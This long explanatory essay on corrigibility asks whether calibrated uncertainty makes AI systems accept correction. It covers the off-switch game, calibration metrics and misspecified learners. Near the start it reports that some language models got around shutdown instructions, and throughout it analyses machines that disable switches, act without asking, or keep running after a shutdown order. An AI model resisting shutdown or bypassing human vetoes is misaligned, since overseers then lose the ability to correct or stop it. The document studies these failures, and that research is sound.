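# Are learned uncertainty estimates reliable enough to make AI systems accept correction?

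## Accepting correction because one is uncertain

In AI safety, a system is corrigible if it is disposed to accept human correction, including shutdown, without resisting or evading it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced this use of the word in *Corrigibility* (2015) and set four conditions. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, it repairs the damage or at least reports it. It also preserves the programmers' ability to make corrections when it modifies itself or builds other systems. Some later work, including *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), addresses only how to design an agent that shuts down on request and does nothing to prevent the request.

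Ordinary software is easy to correct because the programmer can stop the program and edit it. Correction becomes difficult when a system is capable enough to plan around the programmer. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) repeats a standard illustration from *Human Compatible*, a book by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. A machine with the objective of fetching coffee fails if someone switches it off on the way, and a sufficiently intelligent machine will take that into account. It doesn't need a survival instinct to do so, because staying switched on is useful for fetching coffee, as it is for nearly any other objective.

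*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues warned language models, partway through a series of tasks, that starting the next task would shut them down. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented the shutdown instruction and carried on.

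### The argument

Russell's remedy, in his slides for the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell Workshop* (2017), is to have the robot serve human wishes while leaving it unsure what they are, rather than give it an objective. His argument has four steps.

1. The machine's only aim is to bring about what people want.
2. The machine does not know exactly what that is.
3. A person's objection to a planned action is evidence about what that person wants, and so evidence that the action is a bad one.
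4. By its own aim, then, the machine gains by letting people object before it acts.

The first three steps stay close to the principles of *Human Compatible*, which Russell restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, turned the argument into a theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In their model, a machine can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide, which is called deference. They prove that deferring is never worse than the other two options if the human is rational. If the human allows the action, the machine loses nothing by having waited, and a rational human stops the action only when it would have made things worse. The value of asking is how much better the machine can expect to do by deferring than by making the best choice it could alone.

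Uncertainty about the objective changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent can still learn more about that objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent that could never learn more would behave exactly as if it were pursuing the average of all the candidate objectives. This equivalence fails when a person controls an off switch, because the person's decision to use it or not can inform the agent about the objective. Russell remarks that AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that machines are uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of actions, but mostly continued to treat the objective as known.

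### Why not add a switch to a fixed objective?

The obvious alternative is to write the objective down and attach an off switch. Soares and colleagues had worked through this the year before. Designers could give a machine one utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, that applies while nobody has pressed the button, and another, rewarding shutdown, that applies once somebody has. If shutdown earns too few points, the machine gains by keeping people away from the button, by force or deceit. If it earns too many, the machine gains by provoking someone into pressing it, perhaps by deliberately behaving alarmingly. Balancing the two functions removes both incentives and leaves the machine indifferent to the button. Soares and colleagues also rejected penalties for deceiving people or blocking the switch, because the machine would still have a reason to search for some trick that the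 wording of the penalty missed. They compare this to a toaster that burns bread, which nobody would sensibly repair by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted the machine to have a positive reason to leave the switch alone, rather than merely be indifferent to it. A machine that models the person at the switch as a random event, like lightning, never has such a reason. Their model treats pressing the switch as a judgement by someone who knows more about the goal than the machine does, so a machine that pursues the same goal has reason to keep the switch working.

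Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough to make a machine accept correction. They imagine a machine that must maximise people's internal satisfaction and is uncertain only about what produces it. Such a machine would have reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it would not consider that its designers might have given it the wrong objective.

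### Having doubt, placing it and using it

"The machine does not know" covers three separate properties, and a machine can have one without the others.

The machine's calculations must include its uncertainty about what humans want, but ordinary neural networks often output a single best guess. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the human is boundedly rational, and so makes some mistakes, a machine stays under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about the human's utility.

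The machine's uncertainty must also be larger where its errors are larger. This hardly matters with a perfectly rational human, since the slightest doubt makes waiting worthwhile. But real people sometimes stop actions that were fine, so the machine has to weigh its own chance of being wrong against theirs. If it is badly mistaken but very confident, it will attribute the objection to human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an under-confident one is ineffective. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also includes calibrated uncertainty among the conditions without which the result weakens. Calibration is most of the difficulty, because a designer can program a machine to represent uncertainty and to ask when it is high, but whether it is high in the right places depends on what the machine has learned.

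The machine must then act on its uncertainty. An assistant may internally estimate a 55% chance that its owner wants a file deleted and delete it anyway, because its training rewarded finishing tasks but not asking questions.

### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example: if a calibrated model makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence, 80 of them should be right. A small invented example illustrates the common measures. Two assistants, A and B, look at the same ten emails and state how confident they are that the owner wants each one deleted. The table shows their confidence and whether the owner wanted the email deleted.

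| Email | Owner wants it deleted? | A's confidence | B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 60% |
| 2 | Yes | 95% | 60% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 60% |
| 4 | Yes | 95% | 60% |
| 5 | Yes | 95% | 60% |
| 6 | Yes | 85% | 60% |
| 7 | No | 85% | 60% |
| 8 | No | 85% | 60% |
| 9 | No | 85% | 60% |
| 10 | No | 85% | 60% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

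ECE = Σ (size of group ÷ total) × |accuracy − confidence|

A was right five times out of five when its confidence was 95%, a gap of 5 points, and once out of five when its confidence was 85%, a gap of 65 points. Each group holds half the emails, so A's ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.35, which is very bad. B's confidence was 60% throughout and it was right six times out of ten, so its ECE is zero.

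The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. A scores 0.29 and B scores 0.24.

Ranking ability is usually reported as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that the correct answer has the higher confidence. The table contains 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. A gives the correct answer higher confidence in 20 of them and ties on the other four. A tie counts as half a win, following the convention in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), so A scores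 22 out of 24, or 0.92. B ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

A ranks emails well despite being badly calibrated, while B is perfectly calibrated but gives every email the same confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) states that any model with constant confidence equal to its overall accuracy, as B has, will always have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero.

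This difference affects how usefully each assistant defers to the owner. Suppose both must ask whenever their confidence is below 80%. A asks about nothing and deletes four emails the owner wanted to keep, while B asks about all ten. If the threshold is raised to 90%, A asks about emails 6 to 10, which catches every mistake with only one needless question, but B still asks about everything. Someone with a record of past outcomes could also relabel A's scores, changing 95% to 100% and 85% to 20%. On these ten emails, that keeps the ranking the same and lowers the Brier score to 0.08. Relabelling B's scores would not separate its mistakes from its correct decisions.

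Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider ranking less useful in deployment than calibration, because a system can rank its answers well even if its confidence scores don't match how often it is right. They have a point when someone sets the confidence threshold in advance, as A's four lost emails show. But rescaling can correct the scores and can't supply a missing ranking, so a machine that must ask selectively needs both ranking and calibration.

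### Where the doubt comes from

Asking a question can resolve only some kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. The assistant has never seen an email from a notary and does not know what its owner does with them, but the owner knows, so asking helps. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and more data would not remove it. Whether the owner will need a delivery notice depends on whether the parcel goes missing, which the owner cannot foresee either. The argument for deference mainly concerns epistemic uncertainty, which some methods try to estimate from disagreement among several trained models. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, caution that the division is a modelling convention. In the parcel example, some of the uncertainty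 classed as aleatoric would become epistemic if the assistant had access to the courier's records.

The notary's email is also a small case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets. A learned model is most likely to go wrong on inputs far from its training data, called out-of-distribution inputs, so its uncertainty there matters most to the argument. Gillis and Trappenberg call calibration on familiar data a weak predictor of behaviour under shift. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) suggested that an agent could defer to a human on inputs unlike its training data, but judged that deep learning techniques at the time did not estimate uncertainty well enough to do this reliably.

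A reward model is the closest thing in current practice to a machine's estimate of what people want. It scores how much people would like an output. Typically, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways of attaching an uncertainty estimate to the reward model's score, to account for the limited number of comparisons it was trained on.

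### Evidence from language models

Developers do not build today's leading language models to explicitly maximise a human utility that the models are uncertain about. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, again including Russell and Dragan, argue that training on human ratings does not encourage a model to stay uncertain about its user's goals, and that rewarding single well-liked replies discourages clarifying questions. They built an assistant that does maintain this uncertainty, in the video game Minecraft. It helps a player build a house without seeing the plan, which is one of more than 10^400 possibilities, and keeps a probability for each type of block at each location. In one example, it built the walls too tall, the player broke a single block, and the assistant inferred the right height and removed the remaining excess blocks. With a simulated player, it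 built about 26% of the house and cut the player's own actions from 245 to 179. The paper only outlines how the method might work for language models.

Evidence about language models therefore bears on the argument only indirectly. An overconfident chatbot does not refute a theorem about agents with correct probabilities over human wishes, and a chatbot that accepts shutdown may do so because training rewarded obedience, not because it is uncertain. Tests of these models can show whether present learning methods yield estimates as good as the argument assumes, and anyone building Russell's machine today would probably use the same methods. Developers publish little about the quality of these estimates. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none reported calibration.

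### What counts as reliable enough

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC don't measure how much harm a mistake does. If an assistant marks a thousand emails for deletion at 99% confidence and is right about 990 of them, its ECE is zero, whether the other ten are all newsletters or include the only copy of a signed contract. The owner could tolerate poor estimates about newsletters, but not the loss of the contract. He could also tolerate a fair number of needless questions, until there were so many that he started approving requests without reading them. For the purpose of accepting correction, a machine's uncertainty estimates are reliable enough if they lead it to ask when acting would do serious harm.

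## Proofs about ideal agents and how much uncertainty they need

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example of Russell's to show the value of asking before acting. Rob, an AI assistant, has to decide whether to book Alice an expensive hotel, and doesn't know how much she would like it. Rob considers every value from −40 to 60 equally likely, where zero is the value of not booking. Booking is worth 10 on average, so if Rob could only book or do nothing, it would book. But it can also propose the booking and wait for an answer. There is a 60% chance that Alice would like the hotel, in which case she approves and gets 30 on average. If she would dislike it, she refuses and gets zero. Proposing is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, which is 8 more than booking without asking.

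Neth then makes Rob more confident. The values now run from −10 to 90, so Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking is worth 40 and proposing is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still propose, but the advantage over booking has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the same reasoning holds for any action and almost any belief about it. In the off-switch game, the action is worth U to the human. She knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. If the machine acts at once, which includes disabling the off switch or bypassing her in any other way, she gets U. If it switches itself off, she gets zero. If it defers to her, she gets U when she allows the action and zero when she doesn't.

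Write π(U) for the probability that she allows an action worth U to her. The value of asking is then

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the average over the machine's own probabilities. The first term is what the machine expects from proposing, and the second is the better of acting and switching off.

A rational human allows the action exactly when U is zero or more. With such a human, Δ is never negative, and by Theorem 1 of the paper it is positive whenever the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Proposing the action leads to a different result from taking it only if the action is bad, because the human then stops it. Proposing leads to a different result from switching off only if the action is good, because she then allows it. So Δ is the smaller of two amounts, the harm the machine expects her to prevent and the benefit it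 expects her to allow. For an action that already looks good on balance, the smaller amount is the expected harm, which is the probability of harm times its average size. In the two hotel cases, that is 0.4 × 20 = 8 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

The theorem requires very little uncertainty, and that uncertainty need not be calibrated. A machine that puts the chance of harm at one in a billion, when the true figure is one in three, still expects to gain by asking. The gain is tiny, but it is enough because the game has no penalty for asking. Even a completely certain machine has no reason to avoid a rational human, although it gains nothing by consulting her.

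The theorem does require that the human judges correctly, that consulting her has no downside, and that her decision is the machine's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the last requirement is a limitation. If the machine had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, study that source, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* concludes that deference depends on where a machine can get its information as well as on calibration.

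### When asking has a cost

Answering a machine's questions takes people time. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes an imaginary household robot that asks permission before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game.) Such a robot would hardly ever do anything its owner disliked, but it would be practically useless to them. If every question places some burden on the human, a machine that aims to do what is best for the human asks only when Δ is larger than that burden. Its decision to ask now depends on the size of Δ, which it calculates from its own probabilities.

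The dependence is easy to calculate if the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its mean μ is the machine's best guess, and its standard deviation σ, the spread, measures how unsure the machine is. Let φ(x) be the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) the area under it to the left of x. With a rational human, proposing yields U when U is positive and zero otherwise. For a normal distribution, the average of that is

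μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

If μ is positive, the alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves σφ(μ/σ) − μ(1 − Φ(μ/σ)), and 1 − Φ(μ/σ) equals Φ(−μ/σ), which is the machine's estimate of the chance that the action is harmful. If μ is negative, the alternative is to switch off, which is worth zero, so there is nothing to subtract. One expression covers both cases:

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ)

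The table applies it to four beliefs, with an invented cost of 0.05 per question.

| Best guess μ | Spread σ | Machine's estimate of the chance of harm | Value of asking Δ | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 0.083 | Asks |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 | Acts |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 | Acts |
| 2 | 1 | 2.3% | 0.008 | Acts |

Halving the spread from 1 to 0.5 divides the value of asking by about 20. Halving it again divides the remaining value by more than 2,000, because the tail of a bell curve thins out quickly. With a best guess of 1, the machine stops asking once its spread falls below about 0.85. A machine that should have a spread of 1 therefore stops asking about actions of this kind if it understates its spread by more than about 15%.

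Suppose the correct spread is 1 but the machine estimates it as 0.25. It then expects about one action in 32,000 to be harmful, so it always goes ahead without asking a human. About one action in six is actually harmful, with an average loss of 0.53. If the machine had asked, the human could have vetoed the harmful actions, which would have saved 0.083 per action averaged over all actions, more than the penalty for asking. The machine's objective was to benefit her throughout, but it didn't ask because it calculated that her veto would add almost nothing.

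The last row of the table shows a different fault, a wrong best guess, which an accurate spread does little to offset. If the right best guess is 1 and the machine believes 2, its spread of 1 is still accurate, but it estimates the expected harm at about a tenth of what it should be and acts without asking.

Designers might respond by making the machine less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where a designer programs a machine for an unknown customer, and the machine receives one noisy clue about that customer. The customer did best when the machine's uncertainty was exactly what correct reasoning from the clue would give. Uncertainty beyond that point strengthened the machine's incentive to defer but made it less useful. The loss was steeper when the machine had more actions to choose from, because a machine that is unsure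 about everything cannot tell which action is worth proposing.

In a comment on the post, Gleave writes that he would not want an assistant to seek approval for every minor action, and would prefer one that asks only when it is unsure, "so long as the robot has calibrated uncertainty". This preference is reasonable, but it gives up an advantage of the original theorem, which required only that the machine have some doubt, even if the amount was wildly wrong.

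### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing the right thing.

To model a fallible human, they let her approve an action worth U with probability

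π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone she is. At β = 0 she is rational, and as β grows her answers approach coin tosses. At β = 1 she allows an action worth −1 about 27% of the time, but one worth −5 less than 1% of the time, so she makes most of her mistakes where little is at stake. For a normal belief, the value of asking becomes

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how steeply her approval rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is what the machine gains because her decisions depend on the action's value. The second is what it would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. If the human is rational, all of the rise in approval happens where the action's value is zero, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

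Δ can now be negative, in which case the machine bypasses the human even when asking carries no penalty. Since the first term contains σ², a very uncertain machine will defer even to a rather poor judge. But if the human's approval doesn't rise on average with the value of the action, the machine gains nothing by asking, however uncertain it is.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both the bell curve and the β formula. They allow any belief about U and any pattern of human error, and show that five numbers settle the machine's choice. These are the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case. Asking beats acting when

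P(bad) × P(she stops it | bad) × average harm > P(good) × P(she stops it | good) × average benefit

(The paper's corollary contains a misprint, so this condition is taken from the expected values in the proof.) The left side is the harm she prevents, and the right side is the benefit she loses by mistake.

The only human error that appears on the right-hand side is Alice refusing hotels she would have loved, which gives Rob a reason to bypass her. If she sometimes approves hotels she will hate, Rob gains less from asking her, but it still has no reason to book without asking, because booking outright would have produced those bad stays too. A machine that favours an action therefore becomes harder to correct when it estimates that people object too readily, and the people most inclined to object may be those who are most worried about it.

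Benavoli and colleagues criticise this model because a human who errs in it minimises her own utility, which they consider unrealistic. The criticism has some merit as a point about psychology, but the calculation needs only an error rate, because a proposal has only two possible answers and any mistake means giving the worse one. Their better objection is that Wängberg and colleagues' machine never learns anything about the human before it decides.

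*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a human who first tells a machine which of various options she prefers. The machine fits a statistical model to her answers, which gives it a best guess of each option's value and a spread around that guess. It then acts, does nothing or defers to her. The human perceives the value of each option with some random error. Uncertainty is necessary for the machine to defer to such a human, but it is not sufficient, because the machine's best choice also depends on how its spread compares with her errors.

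Suppose, in their formula, that the machine's best guess of an action's value is 1 and that the human perceives this value with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5. If the machine's own uncertainty has a standard deviation of 1, it gains about 0.054 by asking her, compared with 0.083 if she were rational. If its uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.5, it loses about 0.027 by asking, so it would act without asking even if asking took no time or effort.

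Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the machine learned from 30 noisy preferences. A machine that kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Machines that tracked uncertainty, using three methods of varying accuracy, all deferred in some cases and made fairly similar decisions. This suggests that a rough calculation of uncertainty is enough. But the machines in these simulations started from the correct distribution of what people might want, which Benavoli and colleagues concede is unlikely in practice. The simulations therefore don't show whether a rough calculation is enough when the starting distribution is wrong.

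There is also a tradeoff between asking fewer questions and getting reliable answers. Freedman and Gleave note that people find long, conditional plans much harder to judge than single actions, so a machine has more reason to discount their verdicts on such plans. Breaking a plan into small steps makes each verdict more reliable, but it requires more questions, and the machine will then have reason to skip some of them.

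Another weakness Freedman and Gleave find is that the original game ends after one decision. Suppose it runs for 100 rounds instead, with one action worth −1 and another worth 1. If the machine proposes the bad action and the human orders it to shut down, it can correctly conclude that the action was bad and stay on anyway, because it might find the good one in the remaining rounds. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", solves this, since an order to shut down then means that she has nothing better for the machine to do. Freedman and Gleave also observe that the failures in their examples are rather mild. The machines mostly pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan that the human has just rejected.

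### When the machine knows something the human doesn't

The results so far assume that the human knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but still assumes that the human is rational, that asking carries no penalty, and that both sides want the same result.

In their example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, equally likely to be either, and only the assistant knows which. The table shows what running the code is worth to her. Not running it is worth zero.

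| | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. On version 1.0 she faces an even chance of +3 or −5, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she faces an even chance of −1 or +5, so she approves. The average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, she knows the code is modern when she is asked. She still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. But she no longer blocks legacy code on the machine it was written for, so the average result rises to 1.75, the highest any arrangement can achieve.

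When the assistant holds legacy code, it correctly assigns an even chance to a bad outcome. It still has a reason not to ask, because the human would decide with less information about the code than it has. This result therefore doesn't come from overconfidence, and better calibration wouldn't change it.

Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, and that it never needs to defer if the human knows nothing relevant that it doesn't. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant asks less often when the human can see her full version number instead of only the first digit.

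If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, then always asking her is again among the best arrangements. It can do this when the only thing to report is what kind of code it has, but a system that has read a million documents cannot pass them all on to the person who can switch it off. Garber and colleagues show that adding a limited communication channel from the assistant to the human can make the assistant defer less.

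Another defence is that nothing needs fixing, because the payoffs are the human's own and an assistant that runs legacy code unasked serves her better than one that always waits. Garber and colleagues answer that the quantity the machine maximises may not capture everything people care about, so a policy that maximises it can still be undesirable. They're right to raise this, though it brings back the possibility of a wrong objective, which the argument from uncertainty was supposed to deal with. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a machine will defer in a single round of this game if deference is a separate objective that outranks its task.

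### Neth's two objections

Neth accepts the mathematics of the off-switch game but doubts that its assumptions will fit real machines. He questions whether a machine's goals will favor learning Alice's preferences and whether her answer will reveal them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a result about the value of information, which Neth takes from a 1967 proof by I. J. Good. Free information never makes a decision worse in expectation if the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its probabilities by the standard rule, conditionalisation. Neth argues that AI systems may meet neither condition. Designers might want a machine to give extra weight to worst cases, or to use ranges of probabilities where it lacks the evidence for exact ones. Both kinds of agent sometimes prefer to avoid information. The first kind does so because evidence can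 be misleading, and it gives extra weight to that risk.

Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real machine will only approximate it. A machine that accounts for this will assign some probability to updating wrongly, and in some situations that makes it better to refuse free information.

Neth sees a drawback in a defender's possible reply that designers should simply avoid these kinds of agent, because many people are themselves sensitive to risk and ambiguity and might want their machines to be so too.

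The structure of the game provides a better answer. When the human's decision takes effect automatically, the machine has nothing to update. If she is rational, she does at least as well when the machine proposes an action as when it acts or switches itself off, whatever the action is worth. The machine can therefore prefer to propose without averaging over the action's possible values, and even extreme caution gives it no reason to choose otherwise. Neth concedes in a footnote that his first objection applies to a machine that hears the answer and then decides for itself what to do. So the objection is a good reason to wire the off switch to the power supply rather than make "off" a message the machine may interpret, but a much weaker reason to think that an ideal machine would avoid a working switch.

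His second objection is harder to answer. Alice's reply may not match what she wants. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying, deceiving herself, or bargaining. Neth returns to the confident Rob, for whom booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5, and supposes that Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε, whichever answer is the right one. Asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

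This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%, or roughly one wrong answer in 80, and Rob then does better to book without asking. Neth adds that one can construct a similar case for any error rate above zero by making Rob more confident.

The example also shows that deferring to Alice is different from learning from her. At an error rate of 2%, Rob loses slightly by committing itself to follow her answer. It loses nothing by hearing her answer and keeping the choice for itself, but it would then book the hotel whatever she said. After a refusal, Rob would still see about a 15% chance that she wanted the hotel. She would gain 45 on average if she did and lose only 5 if she didn't, so booking has the higher expected value. This is consistent with Good's theorem, since hearing the answer doesn't lower Rob's expected payoff, even though Alice's refusal doesn't change what Rob does.

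Freedman and Gleave point out that the original guarantee requires only that the machine believe people never err, whether or not this is true. Designers could try to give a machine this belief, but it would then treat every approval as proof of what people want. If someone mistakenly approved a plan with a subtle flaw, the machine would conclude that people want such plans. Neth thinks it would also be at a serious disadvantage in any task that requires an accurate understanding of human psychology, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal.

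A more promising defence is that booking the hotel is the helpful thing to do if Rob has good grounds for being 90% sure and Alice often misspeaks. *The Veto Variable* cites a proof by Milli and colleagues that when people are not perfectly rational, a machine that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their instructions to the letter. Neth replies that this defence depends on Rob's starting probabilities being reasonable. The off-switch game was attractive because nobody knows how to write down a correct objective, and deference seemed to make that unnecessary. If deference depends on the machine's initial beliefs about human preferences, somebody has to get those beliefs right, which Neth presumes is just as hard as writing down a correct objective.

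He also argues that such failures can't be dismissed as rare, since misleading answers are common and a single failure could be irreversible. He borrows another of Russell's examples, in which a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. The machine goes ahead if it is confident enough in the plan and doubtful enough about people's answers.

The arithmetic supports deference more strongly than Neth's hotel example suggests. The 1.2% limit on Alice's error rate comes from a case in which Rob is confident and the worst possible stay is worth only −10 to her. For the original Rob, with values from −40 to 60, the same calculation gives a limit of about 31%. If the confident Rob also allowed a 1% chance that the booking would be a disaster worth −1,000, it would ask unless more than about 21% of Alice's answers were wrong. Neth's machine with the orange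 sky could do far more harm than that, so a small allowance for disaster in its estimate could be enough to make it ask even a quite unreliable public. It would act without asking if its estimate left the disaster out.

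## Proofs about agents with a wrong model of human preferences

A machine's estimate can omit a disaster because nobody gave the machine a hypothesis in which the disaster matters. The proofs about the off-switch game take the machine's probabilities as given. In practice, a learning machine starts with a set of hypotheses about what people want and updates its confidence in each as it observes what people do. If the true hypothesis isn't in the set, the machine's model is misspecified, and more evidence can make the machine more confident without making it right.

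### How a correct learner becomes certain of something false

Suppose a woman repeatedly chooses between two options, A and B, and picks A 60% of the time because she slightly prefers it. A learner considers only two hypotheses: she picks A 50% of the time because she has no preference, or 80% of the time because she strongly prefers A. The learner starts with even odds and correctly updates them by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities.

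Each time she picks A, the odds in favour of 50% shrink by a factor of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Each time she picks B, they grow by a factor of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. In 100 choices she typically picks A 60 times and B 40 times, which gives

0.625^60 × 2.5^40 ≈ 4,700

The learner now puts the odds that she doesn't care at about 4,700 to one. After 200 choices, the odds are typically about 22 million to one. If she happens to pick A at least 67 times in the first 100 choices, which has a probability of about 9%, the learner favours 80% instead. After 1,000 choices, it almost never favours 80%.

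Statisticians have long known about this behaviour. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that, under certain conditions, a learner with a wrong model eventually confines its belief to a limited set of hypotheses. If the model is correct, that set contains only the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that belief gathers around the available hypothesis closest to the truth, and worked out how fast.

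"Closest" here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence each observation supplies against a hypothesis relative to the truth. In the example, the divergence is 0.020 for the 50% hypothesis and 0.105 for the 80% hypothesis, so the odds of 50% over 80% grow by about 9% per choice. The closest hypothesis by this measure isn't always the closest in percentage points. If the woman picked A 66% of the time, she would be 14 points from 80% and 16 points from 50%, but the learner would still settle on 50%.

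Berk also showed that a learner's beliefs may never settle. Suppose she picks A exactly half the time and the learner considers only 40% and 60%, which are equally far from the truth. The odds then depend on how many more times she has picked one option than the other. After 100 choices a typical lead is 10, which gives odds of about 58 to one for the hypothesis that the lead favours. Leads grow over time but also reverse, so the learner spends most of its time nearly certain and occasionally becomes nearly certain of the opposite.

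An assistant also influences what it observes, since people respond to what it does. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study learners of this kind, whose actions don't always converge either. Bervoets, Faure and Renou argue that when none of a learner's candidate models exactly matches the truth, the learner may even benefit from departing from Bayes' rule.

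A learner that is falsely certain of a person's preferences expects to gain less by asking about them. Suppose the learner is an assistant that can permanently remove option A, which would save its owner some trouble. The assistant assumes that she either doesn't care about A, making removal worth 1, or cares a lot, making it worth −10. She actually cares slightly, so removal is worth −2. Before the assistant has seen any choices, it expects to gain 0.5 by asking her. After 100 choices, it sees only about a one in 4,700 chance that removal would lose 10, so it expects to gain just 0.002 by asking. If asking carries a penalty of 0.05, the assistant removes the option without asking, although she would have refused.

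If asking has no downside and the owner never makes mistakes, this assistant still asks, because by Theorem 1 of the off-switch game even a one-in-4,700 doubt is enough reason to ask. Only a different error would remove that reason.

### A machine with a sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that must choose between a safe plan and a risky one. The risky plan is actually worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. In 10% of machines, a programming mistake has changed the minus in this formula to a plus.

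| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 1 | 1 |
| Risky plan, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky plan, as the faulty machine calculates it | 2 | 54 |

The faulty machine's uncertainty about θ is correct, since it gives each value a probability of one half. But it calculates that the risky plan is better for both values, so nothing the human tells it about θ can change its choice.

In the 5% of cases where the machine is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The other cases can add at most 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.45, so the human can expect −1.05 at best, whatever orders they give. Carey then lets the human order a shutdown after the machine has started the risky plan, but the result is the same. Shutting down has a value of zero, and the faulty machine calculates an expected value of 2 or 54 for continuing, so it continues.

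The result changes if the programmers hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown order, whatever it calculates. The human can order the safe plan and then order a shutdown if the machine takes the risky one. The 90% of machines that work properly deliver a value of 1 and the faulty 10% deliver 0, so the average is 0.9.

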